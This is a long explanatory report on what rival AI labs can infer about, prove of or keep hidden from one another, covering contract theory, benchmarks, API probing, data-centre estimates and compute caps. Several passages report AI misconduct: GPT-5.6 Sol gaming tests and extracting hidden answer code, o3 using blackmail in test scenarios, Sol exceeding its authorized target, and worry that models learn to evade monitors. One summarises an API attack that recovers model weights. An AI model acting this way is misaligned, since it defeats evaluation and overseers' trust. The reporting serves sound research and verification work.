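# What rival AI labs can infer, prove or keep private: sorting safety-relevant facts for agreements between developers

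## What is the difference between seeing a fact about a rival and proving it?

Frontier labs, or simply labs, are the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they compete for customers, researchers and computing hardware. During 2026, several of their leaders also argued in public for common limits, because AI systems may soon do much of the research that produces the next AI system. A pact is an agreement on such limits between two or more labs, and a term is a single promise within it. Every term depends on some fact about another company, such as whether it has stopped a training run or tested a model before using it.

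In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Their example was OpenAI's pause, in September, of training and evaluation of its most capable models, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A lab that stops while its rivals carry on loses ground and may reduce the overall danger very little. If it could tell that the others had stopped too, it would have much less reason to hesitate. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress for everyone.

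OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, and that these limits should move as safety techniques improve. The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. It is therefore unclear to whom a lab would have to demonstrate its safeguards. This matters because evidence that would convince a rival's engineers may be worthless in court, and a regulator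 may hold records that no rival will ever see.

### How a lab makes a model, and what a pact might promise

The first and largest stage of making a model is pretraining. The model starts as a vast set of arbitrary numbers, which the lab's computers adjust using enormous quantities of text and other data until the model predicts well what comes next. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the computers perform; 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior earned good results. The lab may then use the model for the lab's own coding and experiments. This internal deployment can start well before the public hears of the model, or continue without any public release. At release, the lab makes the model available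 to customers, usually with a system card, a document that describes how the lab tested the model for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it added.

A pact could cover any of these stages. Labs might promise to cap the compute of a pretraining run or to postpone the run. InfoCom reports that Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Labs might also promise to run certain tests before internal deployment, or to publish certain results in the system card. But outsiders first see a model at release, and most of the conduct these promises would govern happens earlier, on the lab's own machines.

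### Observable, verifiable and private

*The theory of contracts* (Hart and Holmstrom, 1987) calls a fact observable when the contracting parties know it, and verifiable when they can also establish it to outsiders. Economists worked out these terms in the 1980s while asking why firms that depend on each other write contracts with so many gaps. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) models two firms whose managers each put effort into a joint venture. Each manager sees the other's effort, but neither can write it into the contract because it may be impossible to verify "to third parties, such as the courts". In these models the parties keep no secrets from each other, and the problem is that the court doesn't know what they know.

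CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The firm and its employees* gives the example of a restaurant owner who wants her waiters to be pleasant. After watching one of them all evening, she knows he is surly, but if she withheld his wages for it, a court would have little more than her word against his. His surliness is observable but not verifiable. If he had not turned up, a court could verify that from the rota and till records. Only he knows what he thinks of the customers, as long as he hides it.

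The same words apply to labs with one adjustment. A fact about a lab is observable if a rival can learn or infer it by its own means with useful accuracy. It is verifiable, or provable, if someone can establish it to an adjudicator, such as a court, a regulator or a third party the labs have agreed on, that decides whether a lab broke a term and can impose a consequence. It is private if neither a rival nor an adjudicator can establish it without the lab's cooperation. Grossman and Hart assume for simplicity that managers see each other's investments exactly, but rival labs do not work side by side and piece together most of what they know about each other with some margin of error, so the definition of observable requires only useful accuracy.

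Hart and Holmstrom give an example in which a buyer and a seller lose half the possible gain from a deal because they can both see certain facts but cannot prove them in court. Each can invest either 1.9 or nothing before they trade. If both invest, the good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 6, so the net gain is 0.2 after subtracting the 3.8 invested. If only one invests, the good is worth 9 and costs 7, and the net gain is 0.1. If neither invests, the good costs more than it is worth and they do not trade. If a court could verify the investments or the quality of the good, a contract that specified either would secure the 0.2. Otherwise, the contract can fix only two prices, one for when the buyer accepts the good and one for when he rejects it. For both sides to prefer investing and trading to doing neither, the gap between those prices has to lie between 7.9 and 8.1. But with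 such a gap, a seller who expects the buyer to invest does better by not investing. She saves 1.9, her costs rise by only 1, and the buyer still accepts because 9 is more than the gap. The buyer has the same incentive not to invest if he expects the seller to, so the best available contract yields only 0.1.

Rival labs face an incentive similar to that of a buyer and seller when one lab's care also protects the other, as it would if an accident at either could harm both. Each lab then bears the full burden of its own care but gets only part of the benefit.

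In theory, a game written into the contract can get round this by bringing an observable fact into the open. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes such a scheme by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. A coal mine supplies a power plant next door, and both know the mine's true cost, but a court does not. The mine's manager announces a cost, and her payment rises with it, so she is tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the true cost is 60 and she announces 80. The plant may challenge her by claiming 60. She then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered the chance to supply coal at the midpoint, 70. If her cost really were 80, she would refuse, since she would lose 10. Because it is 60, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the plant receives the fine. If she had refused, the plant would have paid a fine for a false challenge. She can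 foresee all this, so she announces the true cost at the start.

Hart knew of no one who had used such a scheme in the eighteen years since Maskin and Tirole published it, and he took this as a sign that people who write contracts are not fully rational. The game also requires an offer that an honest party would refuse and a dishonest one would take. It is hard to think of an offer that a lab would refuse if it had halted a training run and take if it had not. Hart also notes an objection that these schemes break down when the parties' shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect, and the shared knowledge of competing labs is much worse than that.

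### Two tests and four combinations

Facts about a lab differ in whether a rival can learn them and whether anyone can prove them to an adjudicator. These two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | An adjudicator can establish it | No adjudicator can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival can learn it** | The lab released a new model on a certain day | The lab's latest model shows signs of hasty safety work |
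| **A rival cannot learn it** | The lab's data centre has the security measures that the lab reported to its government | Staff noticed a warning sign during training, ignored it and wrote nothing down |

The usual division into observable, verifiable and private facts has no separate place for the lower left cell, where a fact is provable to a regulator but hidden from rivals. This does no harm in the restaurant example, where the person who would complain is the person who saw, but many facts about AI labs belong in that cell. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to be open about how they manage risk and to share what they could not make public with trusted actors such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) covers the facts a lab could disclose before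 a training run and who should receive each. On security, Belfield suggests that a lab state publicly whether its protections are sufficient, and tell its government which level it has reached on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND and what measures it uses, since publishing those details would help attackers. Other facts, such as expected training dates and compute, could show competitors when a product is coming and what it cost. Direct private exchanges between competitors may also raise problems under competition law, but Belfield sees none in reporting to a government.

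A term that rests on such a fact depends heavily on the regulator. The regulator can punish a breach, but the rival can neither detect one nor bring a complaint, so it must trust the regulator to look carefully and act on what it finds. Publishing even a bare finding of compliance or breach would help a good deal, since the rival would learn whether the lab had complied without seeing the details. In the upper right cell, the rival can see a breach but cannot prove it. It has no one to appeal to and can only respond by ending its own cooperation, which may deter a lab that values the arrangement enough.

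### Why the sorting applies to claims and not to subjects

A whole subject, such as hardware or safety, does not fit in one cell of the table, because claims on the same subject can belong in different cells. Three statements about one training run illustrate this. "The lab bought chips" is something rivals often hear about, and invoices would prove it. "The lab trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP" is something rivals can only estimate, but the lab's computing records might settle it for an adjudicator who has the right to read them and good reason to trust them. "The lab trained the model safely" would be hard to prove even with full access to the lab, because the statement does not specify what would count as a breach. Hart and Holmstrom observe a similar problem with a clause requiring quality to be "good", which they say may be almost meaningless.

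A lab can replace the vague claim with a narrow one, such as that it ran a list of named tests and recorded the results before any employee used the model for research. It can prove that with its records. But a careless lab can run the listed tests and be careless about everything else. OpenAI concedes that the interpretation of shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", so some part of any serious term will probably stay as vague as "safely".

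Publication, too, is easily confused with proof. As a common yardstick for capability thresholds OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came i-th, and there are N pieces, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i) ).

OpenAI published its own models' progress on perplexity and called the data competitively sensitive. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. Rivals can see that OpenAI published these figures and can prove it to anyone, but whether the figures are right is private for now. InfoCom, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. It also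 reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Outsiders can still check a lab's disclosed figures against one another. Belfield points out that training time, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in some proportion to one another, given what researchers know of scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's inputs to its performance. Four figures that fit together deserve more confidence than one alone, and a mismatch gives outsiders something to ask about. The check works better against a careless report than against a lab that has invented four consistent numbers.

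Even a precise claim can move from one cell to another over time. A lab keeps the dates of a training run secret beforehand, but rivals can often estimate them once the model is released. Belfield expects the location of big runs to become harder to hide because, in his view, a gigawatt computing cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training. That inference is weaker if a lab runs many jobs on one large site. In an agreement, a delay in discovering a breach can matter as much as the discovery itself. A rival that learns in spring that a lab broke a six-week pause the previous autumn can still retaliate, but the pause has already failed.

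The precision a term demands also matters, because a rival may be able to detect a large breach but not a small one. Suppose a rival can estimate a lab's training compute to within a factor of three, and a pact caps it at 10^26 FLOP. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 means the true figure is between about 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27, which breaches the cap even at the low end. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 could mean anything from about 0.7 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, so an accusation based on it could easily be a false alarm.

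What can be learned about a lab also depends on who is looking. Engineers who have trained similar models will notice things in a competitor's product that a judge would not, but a judge may be able to demand documents that no competitor could obtain. If a former employee tells a rival that a suspended training run has quietly resumed, the rival has learned something useful, but a court would probably treat the remark as hearsay, which CORE Econ gives as an example of information that cannot be used to enforce a contract. The parties can also bargain over access. Grossman and Hart assume that any audit an owner could carry out on a subsidiary is equally feasible when the subsidiary is a separate company. On that assumption, a lab can have a rival's records inspected without owning the rival, but it needs the rival's consent, which a pact could include.

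## What can a lab infer from a rival's releases, benchmark scores and public interface?

Once a lab releases a model, its competitors can use it as any other customer can. They can also read the results of outside organisations that run released models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Competitors can learn a good deal this way about what the model can do, but much less about how the lab made it. Even the answers about what it can do often come weeks late and depend on how the tester set up the test.

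### Release dates and independent scores

A rival can see exactly when a model was released, but the date shows only that the model existed by then. The lab may have stronger unreleased models, which can hide a change of pace. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could believe its rate of progress had been steady apart from one jump, but that including internal models shows this belief to be wrong.

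For a released model, the broadest measure is the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 (146.6 to 152.6). The intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the eight-point interval around GPT-5.2 covers about seven months of progress. If a lab's progress stopped for six weeks, it would fall about 1.6 points behind, too little for a rival to detect from the index. Larger and longer changes are detectable: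 using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a second widely used measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this work at a minimum of one to two weeks, but the delay after a model's release has varied much more. Going by Epoch's release dates and METR's log of updates, METR published a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after release, for Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days, for GPT-5.2 after 55 and for Gemini 3 Pro after 77. METR also skips some models, and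 at one point listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as having no figure. A rival relying on METR to learn whether a competitor had passed some limit might therefore wait anywhere from a day to eleven weeks, or never get a figure.

Published figures can also change. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which shifted somewhat, though mostly within the earlier margins of error. In March it corrected a mistake in its calculations.

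### One model, several scores

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, gives models small puzzle games without instructions and scores them by how few moves they need compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

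ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next flagship scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every lab's model the same minimal set-up, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the first allows a fair comparison between labs and the second shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

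A competitor would want the Standard score to rank two labs. The higher figure would be better for judging whether one of them had passed a capability limit, because the lab will use its own tools. A low score may only mean that the tester failed to get the best out of the model.

How a tester treats cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

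| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

If a pact had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would have been under it by the first method and over it by the other two. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A competitor gets such scores only if the lab publishes them.

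When labs publish scores, the comparisons need checking. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, but Anthropic's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. OpenAI also supplied its own score on a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. A rival can settle such doubts by buying access and running the test, as long as the tasks are public.

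### When the tests run out

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, after which it can't separate them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, which made the test easier. If two labs' models both scored 98%, one could still be much more capable than the other, and a rival could infer only that both were good enough to reach that score.

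Several measures are nearing their limits at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and it now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

Testers are responding to saturated benchmarks with longer and less tidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon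 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its own researchers scored them and found none useful. Tests like that will take longer to saturate, but they need expert markers. A lab that disliked its score could dispute the marking, which it could not do if the test were simply whether a program ran.

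High scores can also overstate what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular charts greatly overstate what models can do in real research, citing internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He uses hardly any data on Anthropic because, he writes, it has not released comparable detail. So the best correction to a public score is often a figure that only the lab can supply.

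### Prices, speed and published reports

Prices are public and exact, but outsiders can infer little from them about the model itself. The software blogger Willison noted that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, the same rates Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) OpenAI more likely matched its competitor's prices than happened to have identical costs. If a lab does not sell at a loss, the model costs no more to run than the price, but outsiders don't know how much less it costs.

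A rival can learn more from price changes. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI cut its token prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra, while its cost per task on the professional-work test fell to less than a third of the earlier model's. If OpenAI calculated both costs from list prices, the new model must have used less than half as many tokens per task. A rival could then infer that the new model is more efficient, but not how large it is or how much computation went into training it.

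Speed is also a poor clue to a model's size, since a lab can make the same model answer faster by giving each request more hardware. Speed also depends on the set-up. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra finished its games about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness.

Labs used to publish much more about how they built their models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, and gave competition as one reason. Labs still release some internal measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These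 figures are useful to competitors, but OpenAI chose what to measure and competitors have to take its word for the results.

Even an outside report may leave out what a rival most wants to know. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, but those are also the companies that would sign an agreement with it.

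### Questioning the model directly

A lab can also send its rival's model carefully chosen questions through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the answers could reveal part of the model's hidden design. Most of the fourteen researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and their targets included OpenAI's models.

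They measured a model's width. To choose the next token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. It computes those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and the width, h, is the length of that list. If g(p) is the list that the model produces for a prompt p, and W is the table of numbers that turns the list into scores, then

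scores(p) = W × g(p).

A model's scores can vary in only h independent ways, where h is its width, however many prompts a tester sends. The tester can therefore find the width by collecting scores for more and more prompts until each new set is a combination of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped at 2,048, the correct width.

Many commercial APIs showed only the top few token scores but let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. For under $20, researchers recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which revealed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200.

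A model's width often correlates with its total size, so a precise measurement of it is useful. But width doesn't reveal the training compute, the amount and type of training data, or what the lab did for safety. The method also depends on what the provider chooses to expose. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. A lab could leave its interface open so that its pact partners could check such facts, but that would also help anyone else who wanted to copy the model.

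### Testing with the rival's consent

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models through the other's API, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models and would have blocked the tests. Neither gave the other its training records or unreleased models.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models for Anthropic. One AI system played the user in thousands of long simulated conversations, and another scored the models' behavior. They found no model from either company severely misaligned, meaning strongly inclined to pursue harmful aims of its own. They rated OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, as good as or better than Anthropic's models overall.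 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. In separate invented scenarios designed to tempt models into misconduct, o3 used blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time.

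Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had designed its test software for its own models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. The results were slow to appear, even though the models were already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, before the report on its older models came out. Bowman and colleagues expected joint work of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organisation.

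The exercise showed that a competitor can find faults and publish them without breaking off cooperation. But each lab took part voluntarily and could have refused if it expected bad results.

### What testing shows about safety

A rival can measure, without the lab's consent, how often a released model refuses dangerous requests and how easily a jailbreak defeats it. It can repeat the test and give the transcripts to an adjudicator, although the lab may have updated the model in the meantime. These tests measure the model and the provider's filters together, so when a request fails, the rival may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. The difference matters when the lab uses the model internally without those filters, or when someone steals the model.

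Some claims about behavior are also hard to check because a rival can't reproduce the conditions of the lab's tests. OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. A competitor could write a similar test but could not switch off OpenAI's safeguards to run it.

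Training practices are even harder to infer. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted three practices in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI avoided training the model on the content of its private reasoning, because doing so might teach it to hide its intentions. It also monitored internal use closely and told METR about incidents. METR knew of these practices through its dealings with OpenAI, and a rival could not have inferred them from the model's answers. A model that appears to behave well might come from a lab that followed all three practices or from one that had accidentally trained it to conceal bad behavior.

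METR took some comfort from Sol cheating openly, because OpenAI's methods had caught the cheating and might catch worse behavior. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to the lab's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide. A rival with a customer account has less access than METR had, so it cannot treat a clean test result as evidence that the lab trained the model safely.

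## What can a lab infer from a rival's chips, data centres and hiring?

A lab with a customer account can learn what a rival's model can do, but very little about the computing that went into it. For that, it has to look at the hardware. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how many chips such a site holds, but they have much more trouble finding out who uses them and for what.

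### From cooling fans to a chip count

Epoch AI, which compiles the capabilities index, also keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find the sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse. A series of images shows when the builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and installed the cooling.

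Nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat, so the cooling shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. It can then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

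IT power is the power available to the computing equipment alone, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the surrounding servers and network. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this at about 1.45 kilowatts for an H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit of computing capacity, so 145 megawatts (MW) would supply 100,000 H100s. Epoch often doesn't know which chips a site contains, and infers them from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier.

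Permits can be used to check estimates of a data centre's capacity. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost the same figure. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, whose total output often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources that put each building at between 139 and 190 MW, including the power for cooling, and it settled on 147 MW.

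The method can also produce large errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. It now estimates that 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 145 megawatts might hold anywhere from about 70,000 to 140,000 H100s.

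In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, was second at about 946 MW, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s against 818,000 at New Carlisle, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less computing per watt.

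A lab can get such figures without its own analysts. Epoch's are free, and *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model that also draws on satellite images.

### Hidden sites and unknown tenants

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites Epoch tracks are in the United States, and it often misses sites below 100 MW. Epoch also has trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

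A lab can use chip sales to count hardware in buildings that nobody has found. Epoch AI's sales database, which relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Tracing chips to their owners is harder, and Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the total to unnamed "Other" customers. Some buyers also hide their purchases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

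Knowing who owns a data centre doesn't identify who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and the share of a site that each tenant gets is often secret. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. It also lists Anthropic as using Colossus 2 from June (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the user of one of Google's own sites, but marks the entry "speculative".

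To estimate a lab's total computing capacity, Epoch therefore starts from what the lab has disclosed about power or what the press has reported about spending. OpenAI has said it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gave 384,000 and the spending method 506,000.

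The main evidence of Anthropic's computing capacity is a rival's estimate. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests several explanations for the gap, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips and differences in accounting. It also says the memo may be biased, since OpenAI was describing a competitor to its own investors. Other labs would have the same reason to doubt one pact member's estimate of another's capacity.

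Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Lab | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 2.7 |
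| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.3 |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain because the company owned most of the chips it used and kept them in a few well-studied buildings. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the least certain because these labs share their parent companies' chips with businesses such as advertising. Epoch AI admits in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that its models involve some guesswork.

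### Could an outsider tell whether a lab kept to a cap?

Suppose a rival did know exactly how many chips a lab had used for a training run. The compute of the run would be

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), could perform 10^20 operations a second at full utilisation. It would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 60 days (5.2 million seconds) at 25% utilisation, and about 5.2 × 10^26 in 120 days at 50%.

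If a pact capped training runs at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival could not tell whether the lab had kept to it. The lab would reach the cap after 69 days at 50% utilisation, or after 139 days at 25%. If the rival also had to estimate the number of chips, and could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, its estimate of the run's compute would widen to between 0.9 and 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Better knowledge of utilisation would help, but even specialists have to assume a value. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese developers, whose chips matched the H100's peak speed but moved data more slowly. For RL, they gave 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The number format also matters, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and a lab need not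 say which it used. A release date also doesn't show when a run started or how long it lasted.

The size of a site reveals little about whether a lab has kept to a compute cap. At 25% utilisation, the whole of Colossus 2 would pass 3 × 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. A 100 MW site, roughly the smallest that Epoch tries to include, could power about 69,000 H100s and would reach the same total in about 100 days at 50% utilisation. An outsider could rule out a breach only if the lab had too few chips to exceed the cap in the time available, and all five labs in the table had far more than enough.

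### Why capacity does not show use

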